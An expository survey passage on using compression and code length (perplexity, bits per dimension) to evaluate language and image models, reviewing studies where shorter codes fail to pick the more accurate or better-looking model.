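Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. It gives each possible text an interval between 0 and 1 whose width is the text's probability, p, and sends just enough digits to identify that interval. For a whole text, this takes at most two bits more than log2(1/p). Mazor and colleagues proved that an order-preserving compressor, whose codewords sort in the same order as the texts they represent, can also be turned into a predictor. The codes for all texts with the same beginning form one unbroken range. A quick search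 finds the ends of the range, and its width gives the probability of that beginning. The resulting predictor wastes no more bits on average than the compressor did.

Without the condition on order, the equivalence fails if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist. Suppose every message consists of a million bits from a pseudorandom generator, followed by the 256-bit seed that produced them. A compressor can store only the seed, but a predictor working from left to right has to predict the million bits before it sees the seed, while they still look random.

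The theorem connects compression with prediction, but it doesn't cover answering exam questions or writing code. The evidence that compression tracks those abilities still comes from the comparisons between models.

### Counting the model itself

Chinchilla compresses Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, but that figure leaves out the 70 billion parameters that the receiver needs to decode the file. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, so the total for one gigabyte of text is about 14,008% of the original size. The small transformer's total is 17.7% with its parameters included, which makes it the best compressor in the table by this measure.

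Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, saves 0.147 gigabytes per gigabyte of text compared with LZMA2, so it would make up for its size after about 950 gigabytes. A version with 7 billion parameters takes up only 14 gigabytes and compresses Wikipedia to 10.2% of its original size. Counting the model itself, the larger version would give a smaller total only after about 6,600 gigabytes of similar text. Delétang and colleagues found the same trade-off among small transformers, where the best model size depended on the amount of data.

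Counting the parameters as part of the code length would rank a tiny transformer that can do little beyond imitating Wikipedia above Chinchilla, which is absurd as a ranking of ability. The prequential code avoids this problem because the sender never transmits the parameters. Delétang and colleagues mention this code but don't use it, because the sender and receiver would both have to repeat the training.

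Huang and colleagues leave the parameters out of the code length, arguing that their size becomes negligible when spread over enough text. To guard against memorisation, they score each model on the newest text they could collect, most of which the model probably did not see in training.

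## When code length picks the wrong language model

Language models with shorter code lengths tend to score better on benchmarks, but a developer who uses code length to choose between two models can still pick the worse one. The same is true of perplexity, which is the exponential of the average code length per token.

### Confidence

Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no questions. A confident model is right 90% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.999. A cautious model is right 80% of the time and gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8. Encoding the correct answer with the confident model takes almost no bits when the model is right and about 10 bits when it is wrong, an average of 1.00 bits per question. With the cautious model, it takes 0.32 bits when the model is right and 2.32 when it is wrong, an average of 0.72. Code length therefore picks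 the cautious model, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse this situation in general. If a model has accuracy a and always has confidence c, its average code length is

a · log2(1/c) + (1 − a) · log2(1/(1 − c)).

An equal-perplexity curve shows how accurate a model must be at each level of confidence to reach the same code length. To match the cautious model's 0.72 bits, a model with 0.999 confidence has to be right 92.8% of the time. A completely confident model has to be right every time, because encoding an answer it gave zero probability would take infinitely many bits.

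Code length can also pick the less accurate model when the more accurate one is underconfident. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 needs 0.80 bits per question, while one that is right 77% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 needs only 0.78.

Real models are more confident about some questions than others, so Veličković and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained a small transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of 1s. They saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with shorter codes tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between code length and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the longest codes. That copy was also one of the most confident, so its mistakes added many bits to its code. The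 experiment used one small network, on a task that transformers rarely learn to do on strings longer than those in training. It suggests that code length is least reliable on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show how often this problem affects large language models.

One reply is that misplaced confidence is easy to correct before comparing models. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the average code length into two parts. Calibration error is the extra bits caused by a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Refinement error is what remains after the best possible correction. The paper estimates refinement error by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores behind a model's probabilities by a single number, chosen to give the shortest code on held-out data. This leaves the model's preferred answer unchanged. For the confident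 model above, dividing by about 3.1 lowers its confidence from 0.999 to 0.9 and its code length from 1.00 bits to 0.47. The cautious model is already well calibrated and stays at 0.72 bits, so the more accurate model now has the shorter code.

*There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) reports a case where tuning each model's temperature before comparing perplexities would have prevented a bad choice. The study tried to improve finished models by running some of their layers twice, and used perplexity to choose which layers to repeat. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, the search found a version with 17.1% lower perplexity than the original, but that version solved only 59.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.2% for the original. Repeating the layers had lowered perplexity by softening the model's overconfident predictions. Raising the original's temperature,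 without repeating any layers, lowered its perplexity by 27.4%. With both models at their best temperatures, the modified model's perplexity was 12.2% higher than the original's.

When Sukthanker and Cameron searched with the corrected score instead, the versions they found did not lose accuracy. The corrected score improved at every model size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, but accuracy clearly improved only for the 8-billion-parameter model.

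A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident on one source of questions and underconfident on another, as *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out. Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that the more accurate model has the shorter code. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 on half the questions, and gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5 on the rest. It is right 75% of the time and needs 0.5 bits per question, so its code is shorter than that of the cautious model, which is right 80% of the time. Whether choosing it is a mistake depends on the use, since its probabilities show which of its answers to trust.

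Miscalibrated confidence is probably less of a problem for base models. Berta and colleagues cite evidence that models trained in a single pass over a large data set are often well calibrated, and that fine-tuning tends to undo this.

### Models trained in different ways

Developers often want to know which of several base models will do best after fine-tuning, without fine-tuning them all. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether perplexity can predict this. They made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter language model by training it on 100 billion more tokens, varying the training objective, the mixture of sources, and how they filtered or labelled the text.

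The researchers then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning, answering questions with the help of retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs, they checked whether a score taken before fine-tuning had picked the variant that did better afterwards. Guessing would be wrong half the time. The table shows how often each score was wrong:

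| Score before fine-tuning | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 67% | 62% | 65% |
| Gap-filling perplexity | 30% | 38% | 39% |
| Document questions, with five worked examples | 30% | 23% | 30% |

Choosing the variant with the worse ordinary perplexity would have worked better than choosing the one with the better score. Gap-filling perplexity, which measures how well a model restores passages deleted from a text, was a much better guide. So was a test in which the model answered questions about documents after seeing five examples. But a similar test in which it answered from memory was slightly worse than guessing for all three kinds of task. A classifier that combined five scores was wrong for 25 to 27% of pairs.

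The training objectives probably explain much of this. Some variants were trained to predict each token from those before it, some to fill in gaps, and others to do both. Ordinary perplexity measures only next-token prediction, which the gap-filling variants had practised least. If filling gaps prepares a model better for fine-tuning, as the second row of the table suggests, perplexity gave worse scores to the variants with the more useful training.

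A defender of code length can therefore object that the comparison was unfair. Lourie and colleagues recommend comparing losses only between models trained on the same data, and the same caution should apply to models with different objectives. The variants were also all the same size, so many differed only slightly, and Zeng and colleagues found close pairs harder to predict. But small differences alone would push the error rate towards 50%, so they can't explain a rate above 60%.

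Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on general text, so another possible reply is to measure code length on text closer to the task, which made a clear difference in Huang and colleagues' comparison. But a study of chemistry models shows that even a task's own inputs are not always close enough. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained networks to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings, then tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a compound acts against HIV.

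With more training, the loss kept falling, both on general molecules and on the molecules used in the tasks, but average results after fine-tuning soon levelled off. When the researchers froze the network and trained only a linear probe, lower loss was associated with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks. Larger networks did tend to do better, so loss was useful for choosing a network's size but not for choosing how long to train it.

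The loss on hidden symbols is not strictly a code length, because the network sees the symbols on both sides of each gap. It also covers only the molecule and leaves out the property to be predicted. For the advice about test text to work, the text should therefore contain answers as well as inputs, as worked mathematics problems and annotated programs do.

### A few decisive words among many easy ones

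Even when a text contains the answers, they can contribute too little to the total code length to determine which model is chosen. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 tokens in a long report depend on facts from much earlier pages. One model retains those facts and encodes each of the 200 tokens in 1 bit, while another loses them and uses 4 bits per token, or 600 more bits in total. If the second model predicts ordinary phrasing better and saves 0.1 bits on each of the other 9,800 tokens, it saves 980 bits there, so its code is 380 bits shorter overall.

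*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in real models. In one test, models had to find a number on a particular line of a long document and repeat it in a sentence. Code length on the number was closely related to the models' success rate, while code length on the rest of the sentence was almost unrelated to it. In government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended strongly on distant text.

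LongPPL is a version of perplexity that counts only the tokens for which distant text matters. To find these tokens, a strong language model predicts each one twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only about the last 4,000 tokens. A token counts if the full text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable as the shorter text does (a gain of 2 nats) and gives it a probability of at least 13.5%. The second condition removes tokens that are still hard to predict with the full text.

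The researchers measured both kinds of perplexity on 50 government reports and compared them with the models' scores on three long-text benchmarks. Since lower perplexity should go with higher scores, a good measure has a correlation near −1:

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used LongPPL to study how models improve with more training on long texts. A formula they fitted to small models accurately predicted the LongPPL of models more than three times as large. As one model continued training, its scores on long-text tasks improved along with its LongPPL. LongPPL is still a code length, so these results support using code length as long as the average covers the right tokens.

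LongPPL works less well outside the setting it was made for. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports unstable LongPPL results for texts with fewer than ten qualifying tokens. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared different ways of writing out a model's reasoning, all of them short, and found that ordinary perplexity had a correlation of 0.82 with results, compared with about 0.6 for two versions of LongPPL.

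Ordinary perplexity can also help choose between models for long texts if the models are closely related. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a comparison of versions of Llama 2 7B that had been adapted to long texts by different methods. Their perplexity on government reports correlated significantly with their results on long-text tasks. The versions probably shared most of their general language skills, so differences in perplexity depended more on how well they used distant text.

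Averaging code length over a long string can hide a mistake. Veličković and colleagues proved that if a transformer of a common type confidently copies an infinitely long pattern of bits, it will miscopy some other strings that differ from the pattern in a single bit. For example, it might copy a long row of 0s correctly but still write only 0s when the last bit is a 1. The mistake adds a limited number of bits to the code, so its effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the string grows. Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, although less clearly.

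Perplexity can hide damage to a particular skill in the same way, as Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found with financial tasks in *Damage Predicts Recovery*. They use "compression" to mean making the model itself smaller so that it is cheaper to run, rather than encoding data. Two ways to do this are quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning, which removes many of the weights. A smaller model usually compresses text less well.

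Ye and colleagues shrank Llama 3.1 8B by six methods. They measured each result's perplexity on Wikipedia articles and how many points it lost on classification tasks, such as judging the tone of financial news, and on mostly numerical questions about finance:

| Method | Type | Perplexity | Classification loss | Numerical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | Quantisation | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
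| GPTQ | Quantisation | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | Quantisation | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | Quantisation | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | Pruning | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | Pruning | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranks the six models correctly for classification, but for numerical questions it ranks GPTQ too high. GPTQ beats AWQ by 0.025 bits per token on Wikipedia but loses three times as many points on the questions. Perplexity still identifies the badly damaged models, so it fails only where the differences are small. Wikipedia may also have been the wrong text to use. Perplexity measured on worked financial calculations might have ranked GPTQ correctly, but the experiment doesn't test this.

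Speech models have a similar problem. According to *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026), other measures match listeners' ratings better than perplexity averaged over all tokens. The best model also scores much closer to human speech on those measures than it does on perplexity.

### Training for good answers

Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it. Preference training raises the probability of answers that people rate highly. Reinforcement learning rewards results, such as a correct solution or a program that passes its tests. Neither method aims to improve the model's predictions of text written by people, so a model can become more useful while the code length it assigns to such text increases.

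Suppose people phrase the answer to a question in ten equally common ways. A base model that gives each phrasing a probability of 10% needs 3.3 bits to encode the one a person used. After preference training, the model might give one phrasing 91% and the others 1% each. It would then need 6.0 bits on average, although all its answers would still be correct. Temperature scaling could remove some of the extra bits, but it can't restore the original probabilities in general.

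How well a model does also depends on how people run it. Sukthanker and Cameron found that a reasoning model with 0.8 billion parameters often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, without giving an answer. They added a rule that stopped its reasoning 512 tokens before the limit and made it answer, which raised its average score on two sets of mathematics problems from 44% to 54%. The rule did not change the model, so the model's code length for any given text stayed the same.

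Code length is hard to calculate for closed models, which companies offer only as an online service. The calculation requires the probability that the model gives to every token of a text chosen by the evaluator, and companies seldom reveal these probabilities. Evaluators can instead ask a model how confident it is in its answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores confidence by its squared distance from the outcome, so lower scores are better. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right 82.7% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best confidence score, at 0.103. A human tester scored 0.105 despite being right only 70.5% of the time.

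In late 2026, developers and independent evaluators compare leading models mainly by how many tasks the models complete correctly, including exam questions, mathematics problems, programming and longer assignments that require tools. Many comparisons also report cost or computing time. Code length remains useful at earlier stages, as in Sukthanker and Cameron's search for layers to repeat.

Qin and Zhang propose using code length again, this time to score a whole agent system, meaning a model with its tools, documents and rules. The sender and receiver share the system and the task, and the score is the number of extra bits the receiver needs to produce the right result. The value of a component is the number of bits it saves. Ruling out illegal chess moves reduced the code from 9.8 bits per move to 6.5. Across 100 questions, encoding the correct answer took an average of 24.5 bits without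 documents, 6.2 with relevant ones and 21.5 with irrelevant ones.

Code length can show progress that success rates miss. If a component raises the chance of success from 2^−100 to 2^−10, a test with a few hundred attempts will probably record no successes with or without it, but the code for a success becomes 90 bits shorter.

Many tasks have more than one acceptable result, so encoding a particular one would waste bits. Instead, the sender searches a fixed number of random seeds for one that makes the system produce an acceptable result, and transmits that seed's index. If every seed fails, the sender encodes a reference answer exactly. With 32 seeds, the index takes 5 bits, plus 1 bit to indicate which of the two methods the sender used.

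Qin and Zhang used this method to design proteins of a required type. Letting the system see why a checking program had rejected a design raised the success rate from 68% to 98% and cut the average code length from 403 bits to 28. Nearly all the bits saved come from having fewer failures, though the drop in code length looks more impressive than the rise in success rate. By the formula, a success takes 6 bits, so a failure must take more than a thousand.

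The score also depends on how strictly the evaluator defines an acceptable result and on how long the sender searches. In a test with short stories, trying 64 summaries instead of one reduced the code from 292 bits to 128. For a fair comparison, two systems therefore need the same standard and computing budget. The receiver must also reproduce every output and tool result exactly, which is difficult with closed models and live websites. So far, Qin and Zhang have used the method to measure what individual components contribute, not to rank leading systems.

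## Likelihood and picture quality in image generators

Code length is a much weaker guide to quality for image generators than for language models. One image model can encode real photographs in far fewer bits than another and still generate worse pictures.

### What the bits of a photograph record

Researchers score image models in bits per dimension, the average code length per colour value. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so an uncompressed picture takes 8 bits per dimension, or 24,576 bits. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of this size, the image compressor FLIF averages 4.14 bits per dimension. The best model in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) averages 2.37, or about 7,300 bits per picture.

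Colour values are whole numbers, but some models treat them as continuous. Such a model could get an arbitrarily good score by putting a very narrow spike of probability density on each whole number. Researchers prevent this by adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each value before scoring. The average score is then never better than a real code for the original whole numbers could achieve.

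Some of the bits record sensor noise, the random variation in a camera's measurements of light. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of one level on the 0–255 scale, even a perfect model needs about 2 bits per colour value for it. Other bits record edges and texture, such as the position of each blade of grass. Very few record which objects are present. Naming one of CIFAR-10's ten kinds of object takes 3.3 bits, or 0.001 bits per colour value.

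Nobody seems to have measured these shares separately, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) found in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that most of their models' code length described detail too fine for people to see. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. It can also encode a picture in stages, from a very noisy version to the exact original.

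### A short code from a bad generator

A model can have an excellent score and generate almost nothing but garbage. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, show this with a mixture of a good model p and a bad model q that generates random pixels. The mixture uses p for 1% of its pictures and q for the other 99%, so it gives a picture x the probability 0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x). This is at least 0.01p(x), so the code length is at most

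log2(1/p(x)) + log2(100).

The mixture therefore needs at most 6.6 more bits per picture than the good model, or 0.002 bits per dimension for a 32-by-32 colour picture, even though 99% of the pictures it generates are noise.

Real models differ by much more than this. Ho and colleagues list scores of 2.80 bits per dimension for the Sparse Transformer model and 3.03 for Gated PixelCNN, a gap of about 700 bits per picture. A Sparse Transformer with 99% of its output replaced by noise in this way would still score much better than the intact Gated PixelCNN.

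A model that stores its training pictures and returns one at random, with a little invisible noise, generates convincing pictures but needs a huge number of bits to encode a new one. Mixing 99% of this model with 1% of one that compresses well gives a model that generates convincing pictures and encodes new ones in few bits.

The argument works for any kind of data, including text. A good language model might need about 5,000 bits to encode a 1,000-word article. A mixture that used that model for 1% of the articles it wrote and random letters for the other 99% would need at most 6.6 bits more, even though 99% of its articles would be gibberish. Noise in photographs therefore can't fully explain why code length is a better guide for text than for images.

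### What else differs between text and images

People usually test language models with prompts, which would hide the damage in such a mixture. The odds start at 99 to 1 against the good model, but ordinary English is far more probable under a good language model than as a string of random letters. A few words reverse the odds, so the mixture answers about as well as the good model would. Theis and colleagues make the same point about filling in missing pixels, where the existing pixels identify the good model. But image generators usually start from a written description, which contains no pixels, so most users would get noise.

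Training objectives also differ. The language models in the large comparisons all learned by predicting the next token, which directly shortens the code. Image generators have learned in several ways, some of which don't aim to shorten the code. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which image models with better likelihoods also fooled people more often, but those models had all learned by maximising likelihood, and the pictures were small patches. They warn that the correlation might disappear for models trained with other objectives.

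The results of Ho and colleagues on CIFAR-10 support this warning. They measured picture quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which passes real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the statistics of its internal activations. A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike. The code lengths for the diffusion models are upper limits:

| Model | Bits per dimension | FID |
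|---|---|---|
| Gated PixelCNN | 3.03 | 65.93 |
| Diffusion model trained for a short code | 3.70 | 13.51 |
| Diffusion model with simplified training | 3.75 | 3.17 |

The two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Gated PixelCNN predicts each colour value from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts words. The two diffusion models differ only in how training weights the noise levels. The simplified version gives less weight to removing very faint noise, so the network can concentrate on harder steps that affect what people see. This weighting adds about 150 bits to the code for each picture but reduces the FID by three-quarters.

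*Unified Latents (UL)* (Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a more recent system. A diffusion model trained to minimize code length generated poor pictures, and retraining it with less weight on fine detail improved them considerably. Different objectives cause trouble in text too. Zeng and colleagues found that choosing between two language models by ordinary perplexity gave the worse one more often than chance.

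Picture quality also depends on how the pictures are generated. Many generators use guidance, which pushes each picture further towards its description but usually reduces variety. Guidance can make the pictures much better without changing how many bits the underlying model needs to encode a real photograph.

### Scoring one picture at a time

Likelihood can also be used to score individual pictures. A single model encodes each one, and a short code counts as a sign of quality. In *Autoregressive Models*, Dalal, Li and Taori (2019) tried this with a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10. They gave it pictures from an adversarial generator, which is trained to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The researchers could not tell these pictures from real ones by eye, but PixelCNN++ needed 6.52 bits per dimension to encode them, compared with 2.92 for real test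 photographs. As the generator trained, its pictures improved, but their code length stayed about the same.

The long codes may reflect a real difference, since generated pictures can contain pixel patterns that cameras don't produce and people don't notice. In another test, Dalal and colleagues adjusted the pixels of real handwritten digits to try to shorten their codes. After a few steps, the codes had instead grown from 0.6 to 7 bits per dimension, although the digits looked the same.

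Short codes are also an unreliable sign of quality. PixelCNN++ needed 2.1 bits per dimension for photographs of house numbers, which it had never seen in training, and only 0.008 for an all-black picture. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the pictures' simplicity. Across a dozen image collections, the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with the size of the files compressed with PNG, JPEG 2000 or FLIF. The likelihoods therefore provided little information beyond the file sizes from an ordinary compressor.

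Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the pictures to which diffusion models assign the highest probability. They found blurred pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and likelihood had a 97% correlation with PNG file size. That correlation was measured on 1,344 pictures with widely varying amounts of blur, which makes a high correlation more likely.

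Ordinary sampling almost never produces these pictures, for a reason that also applies to coins. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable run of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which takes 152 bits to encode. A typical run has about 100 tails and takes about 470 bits. The all-heads run is more probable than any other single run, but there are so many runs with about 100 tails that one of them almost always turns up.

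Choosing pictures by likelihood therefore favours simple ones. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, generated 12,000 pictures with a diffusion model and kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihood. The pictures that scored best had plain backgrounds and were not noticeably better. The researchers compared this with other ways of choosing 10,000. In the table, precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that resemble generated ones:

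| How they chose the pictures | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.31 | 58.9% | 70.7% |
| Highest likelihood | 11.86 | 58.2% | 70.5% |
| Lowest generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 61.3% | 69.6% |
| Lowest rarity | 10.09 | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Highest realism | 9.76 | 68.0% | 66.3% |

Likelihood did slightly worse than choosing at random. Generative uncertainty, the researchers' own method, slightly varies the generator's weights and checks whether the content of the picture changes. Rarity and realism measure how close a picture is to real ones, using the internal activations of a recognition network. FID relies on the same kind of network, which probably gives rarity and realism an advantage. All three alternatives to likelihood improved quality but reduced variety.

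### Subtracting the complexity of the picture

Serrà and colleagues corrected the preference for simple pictures by subtracting the size of the compressed file from the model's code length. The difference measures how much better or worse the model does than a general-purpose compressor. When they tried to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with a model called Glow, code length alone ranked a random house number as more foreign than a random photograph only 8% of the time, while the corrected score did so 95% of the time. The correction helped less when the two collections were similar, and with PixelCNN++ it made one comparison worse. The researchers tested it on foreign pictures rather than badly generated ones, so it may not work as a measure of quality.

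Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, describes an ideal version of this score, the universal critic:

log2(1/P(x)) − K(x),

where P is the distribution of real pictures and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the picture. A high score means that some short program explains the picture much better than P does. For example, any 1,000 tosses of a fair coin take 1,000 bits to encode under the true probabilities. For a typical run, K is also about 1,000, so the score is near zero. For 1,000 heads, K is tiny and the score is close to 1,000. Probability alone could not distinguish between these runs, because every run is equally probable.

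The critic can also be applied to several pictures together. This detects a generator that keeps producing the same convincing picture, because a short program can print many copies of it. But no program can compute the critic exactly, and Theis leaves open how to approximate it well enough to train a generator.

### Scoring with lossy compression

Some of Burfoot's readers wanted to discard irrelevant detail before counting bits. Rate–distortion theory makes this precise by defining the fewest bits needed to reproduce a picture to within a given error. Plotting this number (the rate) against the error (the distortion) gives a curve instead of a single score.

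*Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (Huang, Makhzani and colleagues, 2020) estimated rate-distortion curves for several kinds of generator. The method also works for adversarial generators, which usually can't reproduce a real photograph exactly and may get absurdly high lossless scores, such as 10¹⁴ bits per dimension.

The curve reveals the mixture of a good model and a bad one. With no bits, the receiver can only generate a random picture, which is garbage 99% of the time. Telling the receiver to use the good model takes 6.6 bits, which is a negligible part of a 7,300-bit message but two-thirds of a 10-bit one. Huang, Makhzani and colleagues confirmed this by damaging a generator of handwritten digits in the same way. Its curve hardly changed at high bit counts but became much worse at low ones.

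They then damaged the generator by blurring its output instead. The curve became worse at high rates, as it should, but appeared to improve at low rates. The apparent improvement arose because they measured distortion by squared error, which blurring can lower when the right answer is uncertain. Suppose a pixel near an edge is equally likely to be 0 or 100. Guessing either value gives an average squared error of 5,000, while guessing 50, which is never correct, gives 2,500.

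Diffusion models suit lossy compression because the sender can stop at any stage of denoising. In *Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion*, Theis, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) built a diffusion compressor that beat the best existing generative compressor on 64-by-64-pixel images. *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (2026) credits Vonderfecht and Liu (2025) with extending the approach to large generators, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev.

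Many modern generators discard fine detail before they learn to generate. An encoder turns each picture into a much smaller latent code, a diffusion model learns to generate such codes, and a decoder turns them back into pictures. Heek and colleagues varied how much information the latent code could hold for pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. They also measured how closely each reconstruction matched its original pixel by pixel, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher is better:

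| Bits per pixel | PSNR | FID of generated pictures, small model | FID of generated pictures, medium model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 25.7 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| 0.059 | 27.6 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| 0.083 | 28.9 | 1.77 | 1.38 |
| 0.116 | 30.1 | 2.38 | 1.58 |

At 0.059 bits per pixel, a picture takes about 15,500 bits, while storing it exactly at 3 bits per colour value would take 2.4 million. Longer codes always gave more faithful reconstructions but left the diffusion model more to learn. The small model generated its best pictures from the shortest code, and the medium model from a slightly longer one.

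Latent code lengths are hard to compare between image generators because each system's encoder discards different details. A shorter code may only mean that the encoder discarded more. Bits per byte, by contrast, are comparable between language models because every tokenizer keeps the whole text.

### Choosing what counts as an error

Someone has to decide which details matter. Heek and colleagues found that their shortest latent codes lost small text, which might not matter in a holiday photograph but would ruin a photograph of a receipt. Squared error is a poor guide to what people notice. Theis and colleagues found that shifting a small photograph by two pixels, which hardly changes how it looks, can make a different photograph its closest match by squared error.

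Measures based on neural networks, such as FID, come closer to human judgment, but they also have faults. When Heek and colleagues trained their encoder and decoder on a different set of pictures, the FID of the reconstructions rose from 0.47 to 1.37, while the FID of newly generated pictures rose only from 1.54 to 1.63. They suspect FID is more sensitive than people are to small differences in fine detail.

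*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) avoids choosing a test of realism by using a universal critic that covers every test a computer could carry out. It proves that lossy codes can satisfy this critic, and therefore any weaker judge, including a person. But the critic can't be computed, and someone still has to choose how to measure an image's distance from the original.

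In 2026, researchers typically combine several measures. Heek and colleagues use FID for quality, PSNR for reconstructions, and a score from the network CLIP for how well a picture matches its description. Their text-to-image model had an FID of 4.1, compared with 6.8 for a model using Stable Diffusion's latent codes, but the CLIP scores were almost equal (27.1 and 27.0). They also report bits per pixel, but as a setting to adjust, not a measure of quality. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) uses DreamSim, which compares a generated picture with an original, and adds FID because DreamSim can't detect a lack of variety.

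People also judge pictures directly, as on public leaderboards where they vote for the better of two pictures made from the same description. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) measured realism by how often people could tell generated pictures from photographs, using 749,828 responses from 50,444 participants to 599 images. The results depended partly on whether people had selected the generated pictures beforehand, so a fair comparison between generators has to select pictures from each in the same way.

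## What predicting pixels teaches about recognising images

Code length is a poor guide to how good a model's pictures look, but it might be a better guide to how well the model recognises what real pictures show. Someone completing a half-finished picture of a dog will do better if they know it is a dog. If models learn such things as their codes get shorter, developers could use code length to choose image models for recognition. The usual test of recognition is to freeze the model and train a linear probe on its activations to classify images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

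### Lower loss and better recognition

OpenAI's Image GPT, from 2020, treats a picture like text, with pixels in place of words. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues shrank photographs to at most 64 by 64 pixels and reduced their colours to a palette of 512. They then trained transformers, without labels, to predict each pixel from the ones before it, row by row. They built in no information about which pixels lie above or below each other.

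For all three model sizes the researchers compared, linear-probe accuracy rose during training as loss on new photographs fell. With 32-by-32-pixel input, accuracy on ImageNet was 41.9% for a model with 76 million parameters, 54.5% for one with 455 million and 60.3% for one with 1.4 billion. But when two models of different sizes had the same loss, the larger one was better at recognition.

A version with 6.8 billion parameters and 64-by-64-pixel input reached 72.0% accuracy when the probe used five of the model's layers. SimCLR, which learns to give altered copies of the same photograph similar representations, reached 76.5% with 375 million parameters.

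Apple's AIM models predict patches of a photograph instead of single pixels. In *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models*, El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024) trained four of them on two billion images from the web. Loss fell and accuracy rose throughout training, and larger models did better on both. With a slightly more powerful probe, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 79.4% at 0.6 billion parameters to 84.0% at 6.5 billion. DINOv2, a smaller model that doesn't predict pixels, reached 86.4%, although part of its lead came from using higher-resolution photographs.

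Within one family of models, a shorter code goes with better recognition, though extra size and training may account for both, as with language models. Two of AIM's side experiments suggest that recognition depends on which bits a model has to predict. In one, the researchers rescaled every patch to the same average value and spread, so the model no longer had to predict its brightness or contrast. This raised linear-probe accuracy from 67.5% to 70.0%, although a receiver would need each patch's original average and spread to restore the photograph.

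In the other, they changed the order in which the model predicted the patches. Predicting them row by row gave 69.5%, and a fixed random order gave 65.8%. A perfect model would need the same total number of bits in any order, because the probabilities of the patches multiply to the same probability for the whole picture. El-Nouby and colleagues think row order works better because it keeps the prediction roughly equally hard throughout, whereas in other orders the last patches become easy.

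### The price of learning from single pixels

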